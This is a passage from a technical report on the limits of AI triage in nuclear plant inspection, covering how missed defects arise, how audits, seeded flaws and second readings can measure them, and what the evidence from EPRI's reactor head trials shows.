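An unchanged model may still flag a defect that it missed in an earlier inspection. The probe's path and the noise differ slightly with each scan, so a defect that scored just under the threshold may score above it next time, though one that scored near zero almost certainly won't. The defect may also grow, but this helps only if its signal changes in a way that raises its score.

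Information Notice 2010-05 (NRC, 2010) describes how two teams analysed eddy current data from the 2006, 2007 and 2009 inspections of Unit 1 at the Braidwood plant in Illinois. Each team ran its own screening program, and analysts then accepted or rejected the signals the program picked out. One tube had a worn spot just above the tubesheet, which distorted the signal there. The secondary team's program did not report this signal in any of the three inspections, although it had grown between 2006 and 2007.

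The primary team's program reported the signal every time. Analysts rejected it in 2006 and again in 2007. In 2009 an analyst accepted it, and a more detailed probe put the wear at 73% of the tube wall, well above the 40% at which the plant must plug a tube. The operator, Exelon, concluded that it should have plugged the tube in 2007. The 73% may be too high, because Exelon chose a cautious way of measuring the depth and at least one other method would have given a much smaller figure. The tube also passed a pressure test without leaking.

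Exelon mainly blamed its analysts' lack of rigour in 2006 and 2007, and named the secondary program as a contributing cause. That seems fair, since one program had worked correctly and people had overruled it twice. But analysts at a plant that relied on the secondary program alone would have had no distorted signal to review in any of the three years. Exelon later reconsidered that program's settings, told analysts to check the other available frequencies before dismissing such signals, and added the lessons to the tests for both analysts and software.

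Running stored data from past inspections through each new version of a model is an easy way to look for defects that the model keeps missing, as is using a different model at alternate inspections. Either approach helps only if the models fail on different signals. A new version can also miss defects that the old one found, so people should review any record that either version flags.

### Performance figures that cannot fall

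To measure a model's sensitivity, an operator needs to know about the defects the model missed. Under prescreening, reviewers label only the flagged records, so every labelled defect is one the model flagged, and the measured sensitivity is 100% however bad the model is. The next table assumes that reviewers recognise every flagged defect.

| Defects flagged, of 20 | True sensitivity | Defects with a label | Measured sensitivity |
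|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 100% |

As the model gets worse, it misses more defects, so the number of confirmed defects falls. The operator can't tell whether the number fell for this reason or because the component has fewer defects, and a manager might even take the drop as good news.

Retraining on these labels can make the model worse. For example, a type of faint signal might come from a crack one time in 100. The first model flags half of these signals, more or less at random, and reviewers correctly label the cracks among them. The software labels the other half "no defect" because nobody flagged them, so only one faint signal in 200 has a crack label in the new training data. If the operator flags records with at least a 1 in 150 chance of a defect, a model that learns these labels accurately will flag none of the faint signals.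 Reviewers will then never see these cracks, so new labels won't include them, and the measured sensitivity will still be 100%.

Leaving unflagged records out of the training set avoids the false labels, but it doesn't teach the model about the cracks it misses, because those are in the records left out. Leaks and later inspections eventually supply some of the missing labels, but mostly for defects that have grown large. To get labels for small defects, people have to read some of the unflagged records or add known flaws to the data.

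### People miss defects silently too

People who read every record also miss flaws, and some of those misses produce no event that would expose them. Analysts overlooked the crack in nozzle 49 at Shearon Harris, and nobody knew for a year. Ordinary inspection results show so little about misses that Doctor, Birks and colleagues (1988) used a retired steam generator as a test bed to find out how reliable eddy current inspections were.

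Prescreening may well leave fewer silent misses in total, as it did in the earlier comparison with people who find 80% of the defects by reading everything, but it can concentrate those misses at one plant. Suppose ten plants have 20 defects each. If every team of analysts misses 10% by chance, each plant misses about two. If all ten plants instead use one model that detects everything except one type of crack, and 20 of the 200 defects are of that type, the total is again 20 misses. But if 15 of those cracks are at the same plant, that plant misses 15 of its 20 defects. Chance misses would produce a result that bad about once in 100 billion inspections.

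People's misses aren't purely random either. At Palisades, one contractor's analysts misread the same crack in seven examinations, so a shared habit can spread through a company much as a faulty model can. But analysts' errors are less uniform than a model's, because analysts differ in experience and attention, and a new one may question what the others accepted. Every copy of a frozen model with the same settings has the same gaps.

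However, software is easier to correct than an analyst. After the Shearon Harris staff found the gap in their settings, they closed it, analysed the skipped stretch in the 2003 data and found no other damage. Correcting an analyst's bad habit would mean tracing everything that person had read and finding someone to reread it. Software has this advantage only if the operator has kept the data and knows which version screened them.

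### What to write in the record

Suppose the software enters "no defect" for all 97,000 unflagged records. Two years later, an analyst sees a faint signal and finds "no defect" in the last report. The analyst will naturally assume that a person examined the earlier data, and may therefore dismiss the signal. If the defect is real, the low score from the first inspection has then caused a miss at the second, even though a person reviewed the new data.

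Such entries can also mislead engineers about how fast cracks grow. If an inspection finds a crack 4 mm deep where the entry from two years earlier says "no defect", the crack seems to have grown 4 mm in that time. It may already have been 3 mm deep at the earlier inspection and grown only 1 mm since. The engineers would then shorten the time between inspections, although the urgent problem is that the model misses 3 mm cracks. At Braidwood, the operator could date the worn spot to 2006 because it still had the old signals. After the leak at Comanche Peak, according to the NRC, two analysts working together reviewed the history of every reported signal back to the first in-service inspection and found three more flaws.

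The entry should therefore state what happened to the record:

| What happened | Entry |
|---|---|
| The model did not flag it and nobody read it | Screened, not reviewed |
| A person read it and saw no sign of a defect | Reviewed, nothing found |
| A person judged a signal harmless | Reviewed, signal dismissed, with the reason |
| The data were missing or unusable | Not inspected |

For every screened record, the operator should also store the model version, settings, threshold, score and data coverage. Coverage means which part of the metal produced a usable signal that the software analysed. If engineers learn in 2028 that one version misses cracks near dents, they can list the records it screened near dents and have people read those first. The score lets them find the records that a lower threshold would have flagged. Coverage data would have revealed the gap at Shearon Harris.

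Parts of this are already familiar in the nuclear industry. In a presentation to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, listed control of algorithm revisions and coverage among the key points for automated eddy current analysis (NEI, 2010). The extra storage is small compared with what the scans need.

Any summary of the results has to distinguish unread records from cleared ones. If a database offers only "defect" and "no defect", or a contractor's final report lists 19 defects in 100,000 records, readers will assume the other 99,981 were examined and found sound. The contractor should say that people reviewed 3,000 records and found 19 defects, and that 97,000 records remain unread.

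## How can missed defects among unflagged records be measured?

The simplest way to look for missed defects is a random audit, in which people read some of the 97,000 unflagged records and count the defects. When defects are rare, the auditors will usually find none, so the operator needs to know what it can conclude from that result.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged records contains a defect. A randomly chosen record is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and a random sample of *n* records is entirely sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

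(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

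If people read 3,000 unflagged records and find nothing, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Across 97,000 records, that still allows about 97 missed defects. The AI flagged 19 defects, so its sensitivity could be as low as 19 in 116, or 16%. (An exact calculation gives 95 missed defects instead of 97, because the audit covers 3% of a limited number of records.)

The next table shows how often an audit of this size would find at least one defect, if the auditors recognise every defect they see.

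| Defects among the 97,000 | AI's sensitivity | Chance that the audit finds any |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 3% |
| 10 | 66% | 27% |
| 50 | 28% | 79% |
| 97 | 16% | 95% |

A random audit can therefore detect gross failure, but it can't prove a low miss rate for rare defects. To show that the AI's sensitivity is at least 90%, the operator would have to rule out the possibility that it missed three or more defects. That would require auditing about 61,000 records and finding no missed defects. At $5 per record, the audit would cost more than $300,000 and eliminate most of the saving from triage.

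Pooling audits from several inspections gives a tighter bound on the AI's sensitivity. If an operator audits 3,000 unflagged records in each of ten such inspections and finds no defects, the upper limit is still about 97 missed defects, but it covers all ten inspections combined. The AI has flagged 190 defects in them, so its sensitivity is at least 66%. Pooling is valid only if the model does not change between inspections and the inspections are similar enough to treat as one.

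The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% limit out of caution may backfire when it informs a decision. If a miss costs $100,000, reading all the unflagged records pays once they contain more than about five defects. An operator who treated the limit of 97 as the expected number of defects would read every record even after an audit that found none.

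Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the audit with a prior, a statement of what the operator believed beforehand. Priors meant to express ignorance can lead to opposite decisions. After the clean audit of 3,000, a uniform prior, which treats every defect rate as equally likely, gives an average of about 32 missed defects. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 16. If a miss costs $25,000, reading the remaining records breaks even at about 19 missed defects, so the operator would read them under the uniform prior but not under the Jeffreys prior. A prior based on real evidence is better, but if that evidence suggests one missed defect, a clean audit of 3% of the records will hardly change the estimate, so the operator needs a better source of evidence than the audit.

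### Seeded flaws

Random audits are inefficient because almost every record in them is sound. An operator can avoid this by placing known flaws in the data and counting how many the AI flags. If the AI detects a share *d* of such flaws, it flags all *n* of them with probability *d*^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed:

| Flaws seeded and flagged | Detection shown with 95% confidence |
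|---:|---:|
| 29 of 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 of 299 | at least 99% |

Aerospace companies usually require 90% detection with 95% confidence, according to *Report from the Aerospace Workshop on Technique Validation and Standards* (Bertenshaw, 2022). *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) quotes ENIQ's warning that demonstrating 95% detection would need 59 flaws of each type of concern. The paper's own table lists 28, 58 and 298 flaws because its calculations start from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as one extra success.

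Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good models. A model that detects 99% of the seeded flaws has only a 55% chance of flagging 59 out of 59. An operator can instead allow one miss in 93 flaws, which demonstrates the same 95% detection rate and gives the good model a 76% chance of passing. The operator must choose the number of flaws beforehand, because adding flaws until the model passes would make the stated confidence too high.

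These figures apply only to flaws like those seeded. If one real defect in ten is of a type that nobody seeded, finding all 59 seeded flaws shows at least 95% detection for the other nine tenths, but only at least about 86% overall. The 59 flaws must also be separate examples, not one crack copied into 59 scans.

Test designers often choose difficult flaws. Gandossi and Simola calculate that finding 10 out of 10 of the hardest flaws can justify about as much confidence as finding 20 out of 20 average ones. They assume that the remaining flaws are at least as easy to detect as those tested. This assumption is hard to check even in conventional inspection, where a crack's tilt or roughness may matter more than its size. In one ultrasonic method that relies on signals from the crack tips, a larger buried crack may be harder to detect than a smaller one if the larger crack's tip is closer to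 the surface.

The assumption is even weaker for a trained model. The network that PNNL trained on saw cuts missed a fatigue crack whose relative depth was more than twice that of the cuts. The flaws that are hard for a model to detect may differ from those an engineer would expect, so seeded flaws should cover a wide range of signals, not just small sizes.

Realistic flaws are expensive to make. Bertenshaw reports that companies are increasingly replacing physical trials with computer simulations, which can cover many more combinations of part, probe and flaw. But a simulated flaw tests only the features that the simulation reproduces, so an operator should check some of the results against tests on real cracks.

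### Reading more records near the threshold

An operator can also make an audit more productive by reading a larger share of the records that scored just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of missed defects, each defect found then has to count for the records like it that nobody read. If a record had probability *π* of entering the sample, a defect in it counts as 1/*π* defects:

estimated number of missed defects = sum of 1/*π* over the defects found.

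Suppose the AI missed 10 defects, and five of them are among the 5,000 records just below the threshold. Auditors read 2,500 of these records (*π* = 1/2) and 500 of the other 92,000 (*π* = 1/184). On average they find 2.5 defects, while a simple random audit of 3,000 records would find 0.3.

If they find two defects, both near the threshold, the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4 missed defects, which puts the AI's sensitivity at 19 in 23, or 83%, when the true figure is 66%. If they also find a defect among the 500 low-scoring records, the estimate rises from 4 to 188. The formula is correct on average over many audits, but the estimate from a single audit can be far too low or far too high.

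Weighting also makes a clean result less conclusive. If auditors find no defects in 500 low-scoring records, there could still be as many as about 550 among the 92,000, compared with 97 overall after a clean plain audit. A plain audit is therefore better for ruling out a large failure, although a weighted one is better for finding defects to learn from. Both audits must include some low-scoring records, because no formula can estimate the defects in any part of the data where *π* is zero, and a frozen model is most likely to keep missing the defects it scores near zero.

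### A second reading of all the data

An operator could have people read every record from one inspection without seeing the AI's results. Suppose that in the example inspection, the AI finds 19 defects, the people find 16, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 different defects, and the overlap helps estimate how many the AI and the people both missed.

Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the AI found 15 of the people's 16 defects, or 94%. If it also found 94% of all defects, its 19 finds imply a total of

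19 × 16 / 15 = 20.3.

The estimated number of defects that both missed is therefore about 0.3, but this relies on little data. With 15 of 16 found, the AI's true sensitivity could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

The estimate also assumes that the two readers miss defects independently. If five more defects return signals too faint for either reader to detect, the counts stay at 19, 16 and 15 and the estimate stays at 20.3, although the true total is 25. Correlated misses make the estimate too low, and this error cannot be detected from the three counts.

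Comanche Peak gives an idea of how large the error can be. Both original analyses detected five of the cracks there, and only one or the other detected seven more. From those counts, capture-recapture would have predicted that both had missed at most two or three cracks, but they had missed eight. With so few cracks, chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator should treat the estimate as a minimum and choose a second reader that works as differently from the AI as possible, preferably using data from another type of probe.

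A full second reading of the example inspection costs $500,000. Reading a random tenth of the records would cost $50,000 but include only about two defects, too few for a useful estimate. Operators with many similar inspections can occasionally read one in full, or read a section where past inspections found many defects. Reading such a section measures the AI's performance there, but the AI may perform differently elsewhere.

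### What later events reveal

Later inspections reveal some missed defects. When one finds a crack, engineers can check whether the earlier data already contained a signal and how the AI scored it. This method needs no seeded flaws and may expose a type of defect that nobody had thought of, but it can take years and mostly detects defects that have grown. If the same model screens the later inspection, the count will still omit the defects it always misses.

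Destructive examination can find flaws that returned no usable signal in the scan, because a laboratory cuts up the part and inspects the metal itself. Operators can do this only with parts they have removed from service. If they removed those parts because an inspection had found defects, the parts contain more defects than those left in service, and probably more obvious ones.

Counting leaks and failures is the least useful way to measure missed defects because they appear last and depend on whether a defect grew. A year without a leak does not mean the AI caught every defect. The crack in nozzle 49 at Shearon Harris went unnoticed for a year without leaking.

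### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated affects how often people check a record's true condition. Under prescreening, people check all the flagged records and hardly any of the others, which makes sensitivity look too high.

A small audit doesn't remove the bias if the operator simply adds its results to those from the flagged records. Suppose people review all 3,000 flagged records and find 19 defects, then read a random 3,000 of the unflagged records and find one. The audit covered only about a thirty-second of the unflagged records, so reporting that the AI flagged 19 of 20 known defects, or 95%, would probably overstate the share of all defects it flagged.

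In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction for this bias in medical tests. It applies the defect rate among the checked records to all records with the same test result:

sensitivity = *N*(flagged) × *d*(flagged) / [*N*(flagged) × *d*(flagged) + *N*(unflagged) × *d*(unflagged)].

Here *N* is the number of records in a group and *d* is the share of its checked records that contain a defect. In the example, one defect in 3,000 checked records implies about 32 among the 97,000 unflagged records, so the corrected sensitivity is 19 in 51, or 37%. This estimate is very uncertain, because one defect in 3,000 is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 180 missed defects. If the check finds no defects, the correction gives a sensitivity of 100%, and the operator has to use the upper limit on missed defects instead.

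The correction assumes that, among records with the same test result, whether a record is checked is unrelated to whether it contains a defect. Suppose engineers open 50 unflagged records because they saw boric acid nearby, and find five defects. Scaling up that rate would give an implausible estimate of 9,700 missed defects. The operator should log why each record was opened and scale up only the results from random samples. It should count the five defects found near the boric acid without scaling them up.

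### How lawyers audit discarded documents

In large American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Software often ranks millions of documents, and lawyers read only those at the top. They can check the result with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, or one minus the negative predictive value.

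A low elusion rate can be as misleading as a high negative predictive value. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. Of a million documents, 100,000 are relevant. The review discards 900,000 documents, and only 5% of those are relevant. But that 5% is 45,000 documents, so the review has found only 55% of the relevant ones.

Rare targets make the estimate much less precise. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The review's sensitivity, which lawyers call recall, could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Defects in the example inspection are a hundred times rarer than relevant documents are in this one.

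An elusion test also misses relevant documents that the lawyers read and wrongly rejected. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, covers these documents by requiring three random samples: 500 documents that the review had accepted, 500 that people had read and rejected, and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert judges all 3,000 without knowing which sample each came from. The parties then scale each sample's result up to the size of its group and add the results, as in the weighted audit above.

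The difference can be large. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, uses invented figures for a review whose recall appears to be 76% when only the unread documents are sampled, but 37% when the sample also includes the documents people had read. The article also cites measurements from real reviews. In a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues, the elusion test overstated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points in several instances. Grossman was not a neutral judge of the two methods, because she had helped to oversee the Broiler Chicken protocol as the court's special master. However, a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave also found a gap, with 100% recall according to an elusion test and 64% according to a blind sample of the whole collection.

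Prescreening has the same weakness. If reviewers recognise 17 of the 19 flagged defects in the example, the other two are among the 2,983 flags they dismissed. A second person could reread those flags for about $15,000 and would find one of the two defects even if they recognised only half. A random audit of 3,000 unflagged records costs the same and would find 0.03 defects on average. An operator who wants to measure the whole process should therefore check dismissed flags as well as unflagged records.

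The court's sample sizes would be too small for a reactor head. In the example, a sample of 2,000 unflagged records could contain no defects and there could still be about 145 missed defects. The court treats recall of around 70 to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but also considers how important the missed documents are. An operator could accept that recall only for defects that the component can tolerate.

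### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports seed their data during ordinary work with threat image projection software, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without it. The software records every hit and miss. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists images approved for British screening equipment.

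Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that threat image projection systems typically alter the images of 1 to 4% of bags. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. If the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than 10% of them, about 100 threats per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between officers' scores came from real differences between them. The researchers consider a reliability of 0.9 ideal when a score has consequences for an individual, and by their formula this would take nearly 400 threats per officer.

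The scores also predicted how well officers did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is better evidence than most seeded tests have, because the covert tests used real objects. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a modest correlation in one analysis and none in another, so the result may not hold at every airport.

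An inspection operator could adapt the method by adding recorded crack signals to the data before the AI screens them. Suppose the software inserts 60 cracks, the AI flags 57, and reviewers recognise 51 of those. The AI detects 95% of the inserted cracks, the reviewers recognise 89% of those it flags, and the whole process detects 85%. With 57 inserted cracks among the flags, about one flag in 40 shows a crack instead of one in 158, which should also help reviewers stay alert. If the operator does this at every inspection, the measured rate applies to normal working conditions. The software must remove each inserted crack before anyone orders a repair, and show the reviewer the original data in case a real crack lies underneath.

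Unrealistic images could make the measurement inaccurate. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 security officers rated 600 projected images. They judged that 34% had a visible fault, such as a gun passing through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene. The proportion was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Officers who learn to recognise such faults may score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

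An AI could make the same mistake by detecting the edge of an inserted patch instead of the crack inside it. An operator can test for this by inserting patches of sound metal in the same way. If the AI flags many of those, its score on the inserted cracks is weak evidence that it can detect cracks.

### When the auditor misses the defect

The audit calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every defect in the records they read. If they recognise only a share *s*, a clean audit of *n* records gives an upper limit of about 3/(*n* × *s*) on the share of unflagged records that contain defects. With *s* at 50%, the audit of 3,000 unflagged records leaves room for up to 194 missed defects instead of 97, and the AI's proven sensitivity falls from 16% to 9%.

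That assumption is not especially pessimistic. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which people reviewing documents missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant ones. Auditing unflagged records is even harder than ordinary review, because defects are rarer and the AI has already removed the most obvious ones. Auditors who know that the AI passed every record also have reason to expect no defects, and ACEDS names this knowledge as a possible source of error in legal audits.

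Mixing flagged records and seeded flaws into the audit sample hides each record's origin from the auditors and gives them more defects to find. The operator can also use the seeded flaws to measure *s*. If the auditors find 29 out of 29 seeded flaws, the operator can put *s* at 90% or more for flaws of that kind, which raises the upper limit only from 97 to about 108. The seeded flaws must be as faint as those the AI is likely to miss, or the operator will overestimate *s*.

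Disagreements between the auditor and the original decision also need a second look. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that auditors first judge each document without seeing the original decision, then see it wherever the two differ, and log every change of mind. Seeing the original decision can correct an auditor's mistake, but it can also sway the auditor toward the AI's result. For inspection data, an operator should keep the blind verdicts and have another person, or a different probe, settle any suspected defect that the auditor withdraws.

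### Choosing a method

An operator with a limited budget should probably start with seeded flaws and a second reading of dismissed flags, then add a small random audit to look for failures the seeded flaws don't cover. The table gives costs for the example inspection at $5 a reading.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 3,000 unflagged records | Gross failure, even on unexpected defects | $15,000 | A handful of misses |
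| Audit of 3,000, weighted towards the threshold | Examples of near misses and a rough estimate of their number | $15,000 | Defects with very low scores |
| 59 seeded flaws, all flagged | At least 95% sensitivity to flaws like those seeded | Little reading, but realistic flaws are expensive | Types of flaw nobody seeded |
| Fake cracks inserted during routine work | Current performance of the AI and the reviewers | A few dozen extra flags, plus software | Real cracks that look different |
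| Second reading of dismissed flags | Defects that reviewers saw and rejected | $15,000 | Everything the AI didn't flag |
| Independent reading of all records | An estimate of the total number of defects | $500,000 | Defects that both readers miss |
| Later inspections and failures | Real misses, including unexpected types | Little extra reading, but years of delay | Defects that haven't grown |
| Destructive examination | The actual condition of the metal | Laboratory work and the loss of the part | Parts that stay in service |

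## What evidence supports AI triage in industrial inspection?

Industrial studies so far show convincingly that triage saves reading time, and fairly well that current models can flag known flaws in test pieces. They contain almost no measurements of how many defects a model leaves unflagged in service. The studies have done parts of a full comparison between prescreening and ordinary inspection, which would require real inspection data in which every defect was already known. Some analysts would read all the data, others would read only the flagged part, and the investigator would count the defects each group missed.

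Most of the evidence concerns one model, which screens ultrasonic data from reactor heads. EPRI developed the model with Trueflaw, a Finnish company, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. EPRI also ran most of the tests. Developers choose which data to test on and which results to publish, so the few tests by outsiders deserve extra weight.

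### Cracks that analysts had missed

In one of its first tests of the model, EPRI gave it old data from a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misread cracks on the inside of the tubes in several successive inspections. The cracks had since been found, so the testers knew where they were. The model flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region at every inspection. EPRI doesn't name the plant, but the description fits Palisades.

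This test is unusually relevant because the cracks grew in service and human inspectors had already missed them. The result is unlikely to be luck, since a model that flagged 13% of the data at random would catch three separate cracks only about once in 450 attempts.

A few cracks are not enough to estimate sensitivity precisely, though. If the plant was Palisades, three nozzles had cracks, and flagging all three shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 37%. Repeated scans of the same crack add little evidence. The test also includes only cracks that someone eventually found.

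More importantly, the test didn't cover what analysts would do with the flagged signals. Analysts who had taken them for shrinkage might have dismissed them again. But with 87% of the data screened out, they might have had time to look at older scans and notice the growth. EPRI could test this by giving the flagged data to analysts who don't know the plant's history.

In a second test, EPRI ran the model on data from a new reactor head with 65 penetrations, recorded before the head entered service. The model flagged less than 1% of this unflawed data. That is a good false call rate, but a test on unflawed data doesn't measure how well the model detects flaws.

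### A field trial during an outage

In early 2022, EPRI took the model to a US plant whose operator had volunteered. EPRI's analysts and their AI contractor analysed the reactor head data as the plant collected it, while the usual inspection company did the official analysis. The operator's inspection staff controlled all communication between the two teams and reviewed both sets of results.

The model flagged about 2% of the data from 78 penetrations, which reduced the amount to review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. Reviewing the flags took about 4 minutes per penetration. That included time to record what had caused each flag, which the team did to learn about the model and routine reviewers wouldn't need to do.

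About 56% of the flags marked disturbances at the weld or mechanically induced signals, which an inspector has to judge. Only about 13% had no cause the team could identify in the tube, and EPRI uses the term "false flags" for these alone. An operator planning the workload should count every flag on sound metal, because a person has to review each one regardless of its cause.

Estimates of time saved vary. *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, an EPRI presentation (Czeszumska, 2025), gives about 2 minutes per penetration and less than three hours for a whole head. EPRI (2025) reports that one field trial cut the review from four days to about four hours. The original account of the 2022 trial gives the same four hours for the previous outage's data, but its baseline is "nearly three days", an analyst's estimate from experience.

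None of these accounts describes the same people timing both methods on the same data, but the saving is so large that this hardly matters. PNNL estimates that a full reading takes 90 minutes per penetration, or 117 hours for 78 penetrations. With triage, at 4 minutes each, they take just over five hours. Even if a full reading took only 30 minutes, triage would save most of the time.

The reviewers also spent more than twice as long per foot of data as an analyst who reads everything in 90 minutes, covering 2% of the data in 4.4% of the time. They spent some of that time recording causes, but the slower pace fits the argument that triage lets people concentrate.

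Czeszumska argues that AI makes the known remedies for fatigue and distraction practical. It's much easier to avoid interruptions for 2 minutes than for 90. This is a reason to expect fewer human errors, but the trial did not measure whether reviewers made fewer. The time savings also are not evidence of how many cracks the model misses, since reading 463 feet takes about as long whether the cracks are there or somewhere else.

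### What agreement with another analysis can prove

EPRI reports that the AI-assisted analysis in 2022 gave the same results as the official one, and that the model flagged every relevant location. EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (August 2026) said the reduction in reading came without any loss of quality compared with a fully manual review. The 2022 trial supports only the weaker claim that nobody saw a loss of quality.

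The trial judged the model against the inspection company's own reading of the same data, so a crack that both missed would count as a success. A model that couldn't detect the Palisades crack would have matched the official analysis in all seven examinations where the crack was misread.

Agreement is also easy when there is little to find, and EPRI doesn't report how many relevant indications the head contained. Suppose the official analysis found two cracks. A model that detects 95% of cracks would flag both about 90% of the time, and one that detects only 70% would flag both about half the time, so perfect agreement would be less than twice as likely with the better model. If the head had no cracks, a model that flagged nothing would also match the official analysis.

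When the team ran the model on data from the previous outage, the model correctly flagged previously repaired locations that the team knew had embedded indications. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show how well the model finds small new cracks.

To measure detection in a trial like this, EPRI would need flaws that it knows about independently of the official analysis. It already trains the model with virtual flaws, which are flaw signals that software adds to recorded data, and it could add some of these to the incoming plant data. It could also examine some of the unflagged metal with a different kind of probe.

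The trial was still worth running because two separate teams worked on live data under outage conditions, and the model handled the data the plant's equipment produced. EPRI ran another trial in 2023, and the flag rate across its trials averaged 3% with a model tuned to favour detection, according to EPRI Journal. This is good evidence for an operator who wants to know whether people can keep up with the flags.

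### Teaching the model to ignore a signal

The 2% flag rate came from a model the team had retrained on site. When EPRI first ran the model on data from the previous outage, it flagged about 5%, in many cases because of a harmless condition at the end of the tubes. The team retrained the model with three files from that outage and checked the new version against benchmark data to make sure it still detected flaws. The flag rate fell to about 2% and stayed there when the plant collected new data.

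On a head of this size, the change reduces the amount of data to read from about 1,160 feet to 463 feet. EPRI presents this as a reason for utilities to share their data, and local examples can clearly remove local false calls.

A model trained to ignore one signal may also ignore a crack that resembles it or lies beside it. The benchmark would reveal this only if it contained cracks near tube ends with the same condition, but EPRI doesn't describe the benchmark's contents. Before accepting a retrained model, an operator should insert virtual flaws where the model has learned not to raise flags.

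Reviewing the 5% had taken the team only four hours, so retraining could save a few hours at most, which may not have justified the risk. A better argument for retraining is that reviewers pay more attention to flags when fewer of them are obviously pointless, but the trial didn't test that.

Retraining also conflicts with qualification, which applies to a frozen version of the model. EPRI notes in its 2022 account that any later change would invalidate the qualification, and according to EPRI Journal, EPRI is still developing a process for requalifying changed algorithms. An operator who uses a qualified model at a new plant therefore can't retrain it to fix a local problem in the days before the inspection. The 5% is a better planning figure for that operator than the 2%.

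### Known flaws in mock-ups

Mock-ups allow a model's results to be checked against known flaws because their makers know where the flaws are. EPRI tested the AI model for reactor head inspection on more than five times as much data as a normal US procedure qualification requires. The model flagged all the flaws, which included craze cracking (a network of fine cracks), small and large cracks on both surfaces of the tube, and cracks running along the tube, around it and at an angle.

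The model's detection of cracks running around the tube in physical test pieces is the most interesting part of this result. The real training data contained only cracks running along the tube, and the model had learned about the other direction from virtual flaws that EPRI used in training.

PNNL also found that artificially varied data can help. Its researchers shifted recorded images, changed their brightness and added noise. The area under the ROC curve of their anomaly detection model had ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98, and with the varied data it was at least 0.97. But this method only varies flaws already in the data, so it can't show how the model would handle a kind of crack that nobody has recorded.

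EPRI doesn't give the number of flaws in the mock qualification. Flagging all of them would demonstrate a detection rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence if there were 50 separate flaws, and at least 97% if there were 100. Both figures apply only to flaws like those in the mock-ups.

The flag rate on the mock-ups was between 13% and 59%, much higher than in the plant. EPRI attributes this to the mock-ups containing far more flaws in the same space. That is reasonable, but it makes the detection result harder to interpret. The model flags small regions of data without marking the exact signal, so a flaw it doesn't recognise can still lie in a region it flagged for another reason.

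Suppose the model recognises 90% of flaws, and the others fall in flagged regions only by chance. The measured detection rate would then depend on how much of the data the model flags:

| Share of data flagged | Flaws recognised | Flaws in flagged regions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 59% | 90% | 95.9% |
| 13% | 90% | 91.3% |
| 2% | 90% | 90.2% |

A mock-up with many flaws can therefore make a model look better than it would be on a reactor head with few. Chance alone wouldn't produce a perfect score on many flaws, so this effect doesn't invalidate EPRI's result. A tester could remove the effect by requiring the flagged region to contain the flaw's own signal and rerunning the test with most of the other flaws removed from the data.

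The low flag rate and the complete detection also come from different data. After retraining, the model flagged 2% of a plant's data, but there is no independent record of what it missed. It flagged every flaw in the mock-ups while flagging 13% or more of the data. EPRI came closest to measuring both flag rate and detection on real data when it used the old data with the missed cracks, where the flag rate was 13%.

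### The first qualified use, at Ringhals

In 2025, the Swedish utility Vattenfall used the reactor head model at its Ringhals plant. This was the first inspection at a nuclear power plant where AI needed regulatory approval. Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved the method. ASNT dates the first use to 3 June, but Trueflaw's own slides, *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, published by the Finnish industry association Teknologiateollisuus, date it to May.

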